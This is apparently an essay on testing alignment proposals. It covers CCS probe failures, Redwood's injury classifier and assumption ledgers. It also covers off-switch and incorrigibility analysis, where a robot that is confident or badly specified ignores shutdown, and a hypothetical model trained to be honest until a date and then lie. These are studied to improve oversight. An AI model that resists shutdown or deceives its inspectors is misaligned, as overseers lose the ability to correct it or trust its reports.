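They first gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. CCS did well with ordinary prompts. Then the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Out of 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting values, a substantial number separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100 percent accuracy.

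Prompts containing "banana" were unrealistic, so the next prompts included a randomly assigned opinion from Alice, a character described as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and the prompts had to repeat Alice's opinion to produce a similarly clear result.

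This looks a lot like the human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues warn of a simpler explanation. The prompt contained both Alice's verdict and the answer under test, so the probe may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice.

A third experiment avoids most of this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to identify a text's topic. In the prompt's opening examples, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company; then she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, while doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods that also used no labels mostly gave the right answer. This is decent evidence that CCS can find a simulated character's view, but the result depended on the method and on chance.

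In another experiment, the researchers added nothing to distract the probe. They used questions that tempt people into common misconceptions and varied the instructions in ways a developer might well choose. With Chinchilla, asking for a literal interpretation gave better results than the plain prompt. If the probes were detecting what the model knew, the choice of prompt shouldn't have mattered. This sensitivity would also be a practical problem, because a developer without labels can't measure which prompt works best.

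### The premise that failed

The experiments also changed the account of why CCS had worked. One of the simpler methods, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which activations vary most and ignores consistency. In the original paper, a version of this method scored 70.1 percent, 1.1 points below CCS. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and therefore easy to find. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tended to agree on individual questions, and concluded that the consistency requirement contributed little to CCS's performance.

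CCS removes the most obvious difference between the two texts, the answer word, and then in effect takes the next most prominent feature. It therefore depends on that feature being the knowledge researchers want, which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) calls an implicit assumption of the original method. The paper proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, which removes distractions such as the added words. This repair isn't designed to separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge that it attributes to somebody else.

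The ELK report had said a year before CCS appeared that false answers can pass a consistency check, and the theorems confirm this for a much weaker check. Farquhar and colleagues report that another critic suggested, in the same month as the CCS paper, that a model's ability to role-play might give it many truth-like features. But none of these warnings identified prominence as the premise to test. ARC's breaker imagined a reporter that learns how to satisfy its examiners, whereas the first feature to defeat CCS was an irrelevant word, "banana", inserted into the prompts.

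Researchers only partly heeded the warning. Burns and colleagues were careful not to claim that CCS could detect lies, and Burns knew about the rival features but hoped there would be few. Testing CCS with a planted distraction required only an extra word in each prompt, yet a year passed before Farquhar and colleagues published such a test. Two of them had experience with testing proposals against counterexamples on paper. ARC credits Vikrant Varma with a version of the most popular winning idea in its contest, and Rohin Shah had questioned Christiano about how he judges failure stories. Their first experiment also followed directly from their first theorem, with the added word serving as *h*. So the theory helped, mainly by suggesting what to try.

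Arguments on paper had also been too pessimistic. Before the CCS results, many people doubted that anyone could separate true from false statements in a model's activations using neither labels nor the model's own answers. One researcher who later reviewed the work had expected it to fail and was pleasantly surprised.

### What later probes assume

Farquhar and colleagues expected future methods to have similar trouble, even with more consistency requirements. A simulated person's beliefs are usually consistent, so a stricter check would accept them along with the model's own. They also rejected Burns's hope that there would be only a few candidates, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet.

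In 2025, Burns worked with Wen, Ankner and colleagues on *Unsupervised Elicitation*, which presents a method for training a model without human labels. The method looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It did about as well as training on human labels at answering questions about common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and judging how helpful an answer is. The researchers acknowledge that it can't bring out a skill that isn't already salient to the model. The method therefore relies on salience, as CCS did, but the paper now states this condition, so a reviewer can check it for each new task.

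Other researchers train probes on statements labelled true or false, or on answers labelled honest or deceptive. This avoids the banana problem because the labels specify what the probe should find. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that people can more easily label what they think is true than what a model knows, and can't supply labels at all where the model knows more than they do. Like the first strategy in the ELK report, labelled probes rely on the assumption that a direction learned from easy cases still represents the same thing in hard ones.

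### The injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested a different premise in 2022. A language model continued passages of fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation that described an injury. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, where even one failure is too many. Redwood wanted a classifier so reliable that nobody could find a failure.

The method was adversarial training, in which people look for texts that the classifier wrongly accepts, developers train it on those texts, and the search starts again. Redwood's contractors wrote some of the texts by hand and later used a tool that helped them find edits likely to fool the classifier. The plan assumed that the failures people find are similar enough to the ones they miss that training on the found failures would remove the missed ones too.

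After adversarial training, contractors needed about twice as long to fool the classifier. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did not perform worse on ordinary text.

Redwood's researchers later added a note to their first announcement, saying its tone had been too positive for such weak results. In a follow-up, they reported that they still saw failures in randomly sampled text, that adversarial training had not made these less frequent, and that some remaining failures were blatant. Redwood had set out to measure how often the classifier failed at all, but the original figures, though accurate, measured how hard it was to fool with the kinds of attack used in training.

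If a filter fails on one text in 1,000, a test on 3,000 random texts still has about a 5 percent chance of finding no failures, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million random tests without a failure. An adversarial search could avoid most of this testing, but only if it leads to the failures that matter. If the search takes 44 minutes instead of 20 to find a failure, the filter can still fail.

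A strict classifier can also reject harmless text. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) lists harmless continuations that all four of the project's classifiers rejected. In one, a character who has cut himself says it doesn't hurt and keeps practising. In another, a mirror is cracked. The classifiers had received different amounts of adversarial training, so these shared mistakes suggest that the extra training did not change some of their tendencies. The mistakes are only indirect evidence about injuries the classifiers missed.

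People had foreseen the weakness. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the project, had already argued that human checkers would probably miss some of a misaligned AI's tricks. But his argument was about an adversary, and the classifier wasn't trying to fool anyone. In theory, the remaining failures might have been extremely rare, and it took building the system to find out that they weren't.

Redwood heeded the warning when it designed the project, setting a demanding target and paying people to attack the result. Its first public account was less careful and overstated the importance of a measure that had improved. The researchers said they had not shown that the method fails in general, because poor training choices could explain what happened. The premise failed for this classifier, but a better search might still satisfy it.

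### When a possible failure becomes an actual one

Before Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a reviewer could fairly have said that CCS might find the wrong feature, which was a good reason to test the method but not to abandon it. Afterwards, anyone who wanted to rely on CCS had to explain why their own data contained nothing more prominent than the truth. The burden of proof shifted in the same way for Redwood's classifier, when the experiment found actual examples of the missed failures that had previously been only a worry.

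These two cases can't show how often experiments confirm counterexamples devised on paper. Both are well known partly because the premise failed, and a warning about a failure that never occurred would have attracted much less attention. The cases do suggest that counterexamples on paper are more useful for predicting the kind of failure than its form or frequency.

Neither the 2022 experiments, in which CCS succeeded, nor the 2023 experiments, in which it failed, tested the central ELK counterexample, which concerns facts that the model knows and people don't. The experiments used questions to which people already knew the answers, and on those questions a model's knowledge mostly matches a well-informed human's beliefs. Even if CCS had ignored the bananas and Alice, it might still have been reporting what humans believe.

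The inspection plan has the same gap, but its developers could at least run the simpler test by putting a prominent false opinion in a model's input and checking whether the inspectors certify it as the model's own belief. If they did, the plan's premise would have failed on an easy case, but a pass would leave the harder case unresolved.

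## What does an explicit list of assumptions catch and miss?

Burns and colleagues stated the premise behind CCS in their paper, and debate's proposers included the condition that later caused trouble for it in their theorem. In both cases, at least a year passed before anyone published a serious test of the premise or an attack on it. A team can try to shorten that delay by keeping an assumption ledger, an up-to-date list of a proposal's premises with the evidence for each and what follows if it is false. Military planners and intelligence analysts have used similar lists for decades, so most of the advice and evidence about them comes from outside AI.

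### Building the ledger

The research institute RAND developed one procedure for listing assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) count any assertion about the future as an assumption if the plan depends on it, even if everyone considers it a fact. For example, the number in "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" is an indirect estimate, although the statement sounds like a fact. Dewar and colleagues wanted such statements on the list because they expected the worst disruptions to come from judgments that an organisation had started to treat as facts.

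Adapted to an alignment proposal, the procedure goes like this:

1. Extract the premises by going through the proposal's choices and asking what would have to be true for each choice to be right.
2. Suppose that each premise is false. If the safety argument then fails, mark the premise as load-bearing.
3. Write down the evidence, and look for a plausible event that would make the premise false during the period the plan covers.
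4. Name a signpost, an observation that would show the premise failing.
5. Give each premise an owner who watches for that sign.

The first step works better on choices than on aspirations. An army that plans to stress offensive operations could have stressed defence, so a reviewer can ask what about the world makes offence the better choice. A reviewer learns very little from a plan to produce excellent soldiers, because every army wants them. Similarly, it is worth questioning a developer's decision to inspect a model after training, but not a promise to do so rigorously.

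Unstated premises are harder to extract than stated ones. Dewar and colleagues infer them from the weight of evidence. A plan probably makes an assumption if it relies on that assumption repeatedly, would be weaker without it, and never discusses what to do if the assumption turns out to be false. They also interviewed the people who wrote the plan they examined.

In their Army case, Dewar and colleagues agreed with the planners on 23 assumptions behind a 1990 draft of future doctrine, of which the documents stated 15 and left eight unstated. Of the nine they published as examples, they considered only the unstated ones arguably important, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective. The sample is small, and the people who designed the method also judged the importance, but the result is still a good reason not to build a ledger by copying a proposal's own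 "assumptions" paragraph.

Planning can also create new assumptions. Dewar's later book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes a hypothetical company that answers a competitor by revamping its manufacturing in an unusual way. The change strains the company's finances, so the plan now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years. Similarly, if a developer under the inspection plan retrains a model until it passes, the plan depends on retraining making the model more honest, which nobody had to assume before there was an inspection to pass.

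Dewar recommends showing the finished list to someone new, with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". He writes that outsiders often add something that seems obvious to them, and that planners have found some of their most critical hidden assumptions this way.

Intelligence analysts have a shorter version, called a key assumptions check. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a US government guide, tells analysts to write down their current judgment and list every premise it needs, stated or not. They then ask why each premise must be true and when it might not be, and keep only those the judgment can't do without. Analysts do this because people tend to perceive what they expect and to fit new information into what they already believe.

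### A ledger for the inspection plan

A short ledger for the inspection plan might look like this. The owners are hypothetical.

| Premise | Load-bearing? | Evidence | Sign of failure | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can tell a representation of the truth from a representation of what people believe | Yes | None on questions that people can't answer | Inspectors certify a planted false opinion as the model's own belief | Interpretability lead |
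| Inspectors find everything in the model that affects its honesty | Yes | Weak, since successful steering needs much less | A second team finds something that the first team missed | Outside inspectors |
| Retraining makes a model more honest, and doesn't just help it pass | Yes | None yet | Pass rates rise, but results on a test kept out of training don't | Training lead |
| The AI assistants are both capable and trustworthy | Yes, where people can't repeat their work | Depends on the assistant | Assistants fail to report flaws that researchers planted | Security lead |
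| A model that answers honestly is safe to deploy | Yes | None from the inspection | A model does harm without giving a false answer | Whoever approves deployment |
| An inspection takes less than a month | No | Earlier inspections | Schedules slip | Project manager |

The fifth premise is easy to miss because it has nothing to do with interpretability. Researchers could solve every problem with the inspection and still deploy a model that is harmful in a way nobody thought to ask about.

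Dewar distinguishes two responses to a weak premise: shaping actions, which make the premise more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In his example of a car that might break down on the way to dinner, repairing the car is shaping and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging. For the first row of the ledger, researchers could shape the outcome by building small models that contain both kinds of representation and practising on them. They could hedge by deploying certified models only on work that people can check. The proposal would then depend less on the premise, because people would have another chance to notice a dishonest model. Dewar says planners usually find shaping actions easier to think of.

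The signpost column is less reliable for AI systems than for cars. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead, but a dishonest model could make such an attempt. A planted opinion also tests only cases where people know the answer. An owner with no reliable sign of failure should say so in the ledger, or a reader could mistake the absence of alarms for evidence that the premise holds.

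### Do these lists improve judgment?

The best evidence that assumption-based planning catches hidden assumptions comes from cases its developers describe. In late 2000, they told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market turned before the company had fully done so. In 1987, they found that proposed Army doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The doctrine's writers revised it to address the importance of keeping that lead. Dewar reports that a typical application finds one or two such assumptions.

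Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented. He and his colleagues had already written in 1993 that watching one plan over time can't prove that a planning method works without a competing plan to compare it with. They relied instead on whether planners found the method useful, which is a weak test because people can like a method that doesn't improve their decisions.

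US intelligence agencies expanded their use of structured techniques after misjudging Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques worked. The few experiments it describes had mixed results and mostly tested techniques other than listing assumptions. For example, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and had little effect in the other.

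Artner and colleagues read a small sample of intelligence reports. Of 29 longer assessments by the Central Intelligence Agency, six clearly used structured techniques, and one was built around an assumptions check. Its analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they weighed the evidence for and against, noted what they didn't know, and worked out what would follow if the assumption was wrong. They also asked whether each assumption had once been correct but no longer was. Artner and colleagues thought this produced effective analysis, and found that reports using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. But they judged the reports' quality themselves and didn't measure whether the conclusions were accurate.

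The same review gives an example of how lists fail. Many reports by the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the intelligence agencies, opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. An alignment team could easily make the same mistake by listing a doubtful premise on the first page and then writing the rest of the plan as if that premise were certain.

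A broader review, the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, set out to evaluate 12 techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and a method for comparing competing hypotheses. The assumptions check is not among them, but that could reflect a lack of good studies and isn't evidence that the check is useless. In a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, about a third said they never used the techniques. Those under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them, but training did make a difference.

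There is evidence that people who deliberately list assumptions can find some that planners had overlooked. Nobody seems to have shown that this makes their later judgments more accurate, and the studies provide no direct evidence about alignment proposals.

### Lists in alignment research

Evan Hubinger tried something close to a standard ledger in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He asked the same four questions about each proposal:

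- Outer alignment: if a model really pursued the objective it was trained on, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: why would training produce a model that pursues that objective?
- Training competitiveness: can developers afford this method compared with the alternatives?
- Performance competitiveness: will the finished system be capable enough that people use it?

A proposer who has to answer fixed questions can't discuss only the strong part of a plan, and readers can compare the answers across plans. Most of Hubinger's eleven proposals depend on transparency tools, which let people see what a model is computing. Some depend on them directly, and others use them as part of another method for avoiding a model with the wrong goals. If the inspection plan's central premise fails, many of the others fail too, so developers don't have eleven independent chances of success.

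Hubinger made the second question more precise in *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021), which introduces "training stories", each consisting of a training goal and a training rationale. The training goal describes the kind of algorithm the developer wants the model to learn and explains why that algorithm would be safe and useful. The training rationale explains why training should produce that algorithm. Hubinger divides the rationale into constraints, which any trained model must satisfy, and nudges, which make the intended algorithm more likely than others that satisfy the same constraints.

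The first ELK strategy shows why this division is useful. The training goal is a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms. One constraint is that the reporter must answer correctly whenever people know the answer, but the human simulator also satisfies it, so the difficulty lies entirely in the nudges. A builder filling in that part of the form must either explain why training would favour the translator or leave an obvious gap.

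But a builder can also fill the gap with a vague phrase such as "honesty is simpler". Hubinger suggested testing how sensitive a story is to its assumptions by asking what sort of model training would produce if one of them failed, since the result could be useless or dangerous depending on the failure.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of assumptions by a company that is itself building advanced AI. It sets out five, with reasons for each:

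- Developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way for the foreseeable future.
- AI capabilities won't stop at the human level.
- Nobody knows when very powerful systems will arrive, but it could plausibly happen by 2030.
- AI systems may speed up AI research, and so their own improvement.
- Capabilities won't jump very far without a comparable increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort.

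The last assumption resembles one that Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, had defended against Soares when he said he thought a sharp left turn was unlikely. The paper's assumption allows rapid progress in calendar time, as long as the inputs also grow rapidly.

The assumption that AI progress will come without large jumps is more important than its place in the list suggests. Shah and colleagues plan to test their methods on each generation of systems to notice when another assumption stops holding. This works only if problems show up in an early and manageable form. If a large jump came between two rounds of testing, the signposts for the other assumptions could all fail together. A ledger that lists the assumptions as if they were independent can easily hide this dependence.

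The five assumptions are mostly about how AI will develop. DeepMind's approach also relies on particular techniques, such as using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, so the premises of debate and amplification need their own rows.

### Why the number of assumptions misleads

Once a team has a ledger, it is tempting to count the rows. Suppose a plan needs five independent premises, each with a 90 percent chance of being true. The chance that all five hold is

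0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

Five premises may each look safe at 90 percent likely, but if they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent. This is a good reason to distrust an argument with many likely steps, but the number depends on how the team wrote the list.

A careful reviewer might split one of the premises in two. If each half has about a 95 percent chance of being true given the other, together they have about a 90 percent chance, so the list grows to six premises but the risk stays the same. A reviewer who gives every premise 90 percent out of habit would now calculate a 53 percent chance that all six hold, making the plan look worse only because someone described it in more detail. A proposer could also make a plan look better by merging premises.

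It matters just as much whether the premises tend to fail together. If five premises are each 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold can be anywhere from 50 percent, if their failures never overlap, to 90 percent, if they are all true or false together. In the ledger for the inspection plan, the premises in the first two rows would probably fail together, because alien concepts inside a model would make it harder both to find what matters and to interpret it.

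In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski proposed a better measure, which he calls the safety margin. It is the number of assumptions that can fail while at least one safety argument still holds. In his example, three arguments each use a different pair of three premises, so the safety margin is one. If the premises are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, there is about a 97 percent chance that at least one argument holds. A single argument that needs two particular premises has only an 81 percent chance of holding.

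This calculation has the same weakness as the first. If all three premises depend on the same interpretability tool and fail whenever it does, the three arguments are no safer than one. Demski notes that alignment researchers would be glad to have even one confident argument for one safety measure, though a single argument would leave a safety margin of zero.

### Stated but underestimated

A team can list the right premise and still give it too little weight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) is a clear example. It analyzes when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is trying to do what the human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

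Suppose an action is worth +10 with a 60 percent probability and −10 with a 40 percent probability. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts immediately, its expected payoff is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it waits, a rational human who knows the action's value will allow it when it is good and prevent it when it is bad. The expected payoff is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot leaves the off switch alone because the human's decision gives it useful information, so its designers didn't have to program obedience as a separate rule.

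The result has two conditions, both of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss. The robot must be uncertain, and the human must be fairly reliable. These would make perfectly good rows in a ledger, but the rows would not show how quickly the advantage disappears:

| Chance that the action is good | Payoff from acting | Payoff from waiting, if the human is never wrong | Payoff from waiting, if the human is wrong 5% of the time |
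|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

With these payoffs, a robot that is more than 50 percent confident that an action is good waits for the human only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. A human who is wrong 5 percent of the time can restrain a robot that is 90 percent confident, but not one that is 99 percent confident. More capable robots will presumably often be confident, so the conditions for waiting are least likely to hold in the systems where an off switch matters most.

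In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) objected that the robot's willingness to wait depends on its initial beliefs about what people might want, and that programmers can get those beliefs wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.) If a programming mistake makes the robot assign zero probability to its action being bad, no evidence can raise that probability, so when the human reaches for the off switch, the robot can only conclude that the human is making a mistake. In Carey's scenarios, errors of this general kind remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued that developers should look for systems that shut down under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people can verify.

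Yudkowsky set out a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference, on the website Arbital. If the robot has learned everything it can about what people want and still thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being good, it learns nothing new from the human's decision. If the human would switch it off half the time regardless of whether the action is good, waiting is worth only half of 2, or 1. Acting is still worth 2, so the robot acts. For the robot to defer, it must be uncertain and also expect the human's decision to reveal something it doesn't know.

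A defender of the off-switch game could answer that a robot that has learned so much about human preferences will usually do what people want anyway. This is reasonable if the robot started with suitable beliefs, but Carey objects that it may not have. The two criticisms are therefore stronger together, since people mainly want an off switch in case the designers made a mistake. A ledger entry such as "the robot is appropriately uncertain" would have been accurate, but a reviewer would have found the problem only by asking how the entry could turn out to be false.

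Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) have a condition that is easier to weigh. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks them by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the best fraction *q*. If *q* is 1 percent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if a person would take a catastrophic action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes one at most one time in 10,000:

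chance of catastrophe ≤ base chance ÷ *q*.

The quantilizer guarantee holds even if nobody can say which actions are catastrophic. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski admires quantilizers because they rely on very few assumptions about what a catastrophe is and because the theory defines exactly how much optimization is too much.

The formula also shows that choosing a smaller *q* to get better performance weakens the limit on risk in proportion. With the numbers above, the guarantee would allow an average of one catastrophe over 10,000 decisions. Taylor's proposal still needs a base distribution that is safe enough, which could be very difficult to supply if the quantilizer has to learn it by imitating people. But a reviewer can ask for *q* and the risk under the base distribution, and calculate the limit from them.

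### Premises that nobody listed

Cryptographers write down their assumptions more carefully than almost anyone, but their systems still fail in ways their proofs don't cover. This was the background to Wei Dai's question to Christiano in the comments on *My research methodology*. Christiano thought that such proofs exclude only some classes of attack and that a theorist can usually describe others quickly.

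Christiano suggested checking this with SSH, a protocol for controlling computers remotely over an encrypted connection. A reviewer could compare a security proof for SSH with a modern implementation and ask whether the proof had an important weakness. He guessed that people already knew of one. If they didn't, he thought this was probably because nobody had cared enough to look, and he thought an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

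SSH is a good earlier example. In 2002, cryptographers published security proofs for versions of its encryption. In *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), Albrecht, Paterson and Watson showed that an attacker could sometimes recover part of an encrypted message from OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, and explained why the existing proofs didn't cover the attack.

The proofs treated decrypting a message as a single step. A real SSH program first decrypted the beginning of the message to read its length, then waited for the rest before checking whether anyone had tampered with it. An attacker could take part of an old encrypted message, send it as the start of a new one, and add data a little at a time. The number of bytes the program accepted before reporting an error revealed the length it had read, and therefore a few bytes of the old message's text. The attack's success rate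 was low, but the proofs had seemed to exclude such leaks.

The missing premise was something like "the receiver reveals nothing until it has the whole message". It would have been simple to write down and easy for a programmer to dispute, but the mathematical model could not express it. Someone checking the proof's stated conditions one by one would have found nothing wrong, while a programmer who knew how SSH read its messages might have noticed the gap immediately. This is a strong argument for Dewar's habit of showing the list to outsiders.

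Christiano questioned how far the comparison with cryptography holds, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary than about keeping one out. Before developers deploy a system whose failure could be catastrophic, he would want them to test it on hostile inputs and demonstrate how it could fail if key claims were wrong, as well as prove whatever can be proved. He also suggested changing the training procedure in ways that seem as bad as possible but still satisfy the safety argument, then testing the resulting system extensively.

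The last suggestion is a practical way to look for missing rows in a ledger. For the inspection plan, one team could try to build a small dishonest model while keeping every listed premise true. For example, the team might train the model to be honest until a certain date and to lie afterwards. If the inspectors examined the model before that date and correctly certified its answers as honest, the developer would know to add the premise that a model which is honest during the inspection will stay honest after it.

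## Do pre-mortems find more than ordinary criticism?

A team that fills in a ledger usually expects its plan to work. In a pre-mortem, the team supposes that the plan has already failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise for project teams, and Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes how to run it once everyone knows the plan:

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
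2. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too tactful to mention.
3. Starting with the project manager, people take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all.
4. The project manager reviews the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In Klein's earlier version, summarised in the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and see a disaster so embarrassing that the team members have stopped speaking to each other. The ball doesn't show the cause. The exercise takes about an hour.

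Klein's main reason for pretending that a project has failed is that people who know its weaknesses are often reluctant to mention them while everyone else is busy planning. Once the leader says the project has failed, everyone's job is to find faults. McDermott (2023) remembers attending one of Klein's kickoff meetings as a new graduate and feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged. A pre-mortem lets newcomers impress people by naming flaws that the same pressure might lead them to keep quiet about in an ordinary meeting.

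Burkeman reports another reason in *Leadership Secrets of Danny Kahneman, Gary Klein, Karl Weick and Bob Rubin*. The organisational theorist Karl Weick argues that people find it easier to imagine detailed causes for a single outcome. "What did go wrong?" is about one outcome, whereas "what might go wrong?" covers many possible futures.

Klein's best example is a project to give military planners advanced algorithms for air campaigns. One team member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting. In the pre-mortem, he said that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours when people needed quick results. The developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise worked because people in the room already knew both the problem and the solution. It's less clear what a pre-mortem can do about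 a premise that nobody present has thought to doubt.

### The 30 percent figure

Klein supports the method with a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he writes found that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Other writers have repeated the figure, sometimes in a stronger form. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping patients stop smoking, describes it as a 30 percent gain in accuracy in identifying future outcomes.

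The experiment doesn't seem to support either version. Collins reports in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could all be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues themselves wrote only that looking back from an imagined future "might improve decision-making", in a passage quoted in the Journal of Accountancy.

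Klein calls the effect prospective hindsight, which suggests that it comes from looking backward. Collins attributes it to certainty, but doesn't say whether the researchers varied certainty and time separately. A clean test would need four groups, explaining:

- a failure that has happened
- a failure that may have happened
- a failure that is sure to happen next year
- a failure that may happen next year

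If certainty is what matters, the first and third groups should list more reasons than the other two. A leader could then leave out the crystal ball, say that the plan is going to fail, and ask why.

### Less confidence in the plan

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, compared the pre-mortem with more ordinary kinds of criticism. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under one of five conditions. The alternatives to the pre-mortem included critiquing the plan, listing its pros and cons, and listing only its cons. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Veinott and colleagues thought the method worked because it had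 people treat failure as certain and focus on the reasons for it.

Lower confidence is an improvement if people were overconfident, as planners often are. But suppose a team has two proposals, one sound and one with a false premise, and is 80 percent confident in each. If a pre-mortem lowers its confidence in both to 60 percent, the team may be better calibrated overall but still can't tell which proposal to reject. The recovery in confidence afterwards could also mislead the team, because solutions to all the smaller problems may reassure people while the false premise remains.

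Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, separated the effect of imagining failure from the effect of imagining any certain outcome. They gave 53 students a plan in which a university asked people to change their passwords within five days of a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure, and only that group differed from the students who did the unrelated task. Certainty alone can't explain the loss of confidence, because the students who imagined success were also told to treat the outcome as certain. But it could still explain why people in the 1989 experiment listed more reasons.

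In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between pre-mortems done alone and in groups. (Their reported test statistic and probability don't match, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, but neither suggests a real difference.) They concluded that a small change in procedure had improved idea generation, but they had measured only confidence and understanding, and left the study of reasons and solutions for later.

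The largest set of studies is in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), which reports three experiments and a pilot by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined doing badly. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. As a side effect, it also made people more likely to blame their imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather. The groups did not differ in whether they took action to improve their results.

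These participants were working on their own predictions and goals, so a team reviewing a shared plan might behave differently. In alignment, blaming something outside the team's control may not be a mistake. A reviewer who answers "Training found a human simulator" is blaming a fact about neural networks that the developers didn't choose, but the answer also identifies the sort of false premise that a review is meant to find. A team that dismisses every outside cause as an excuse could discard its most valuable answer.

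### More reasons, and sometimes better ones

Practitioners tend to judge pre-mortems by how many risks they identify. In EFCOG's *Best Practice #219*, a team that reviewed almost eight years of pre-mortem data reports identifying up to 60 risks, with ways of handling them, in about half a day, while other methods produced a fraction of that number. This is decent evidence that pre-mortems produce long lists quickly, but it doesn't show how many of the 60 risks were real or which serious ones were missing.

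Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closer to answering these questions in 2016. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously had only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics rated each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both scales, and their changes to the plan were more effective.

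The researchers based the scenario on a real project, so the panel could also check the lists for serious risks that the original planners had missed. The pre-mortem teams were better at finding these. This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem can find important risks, not just lengthen a list. Brainstorming is also a reasonable technique to compare it with, since it was one of the three techniques for which *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* found moderate to strong evidence.

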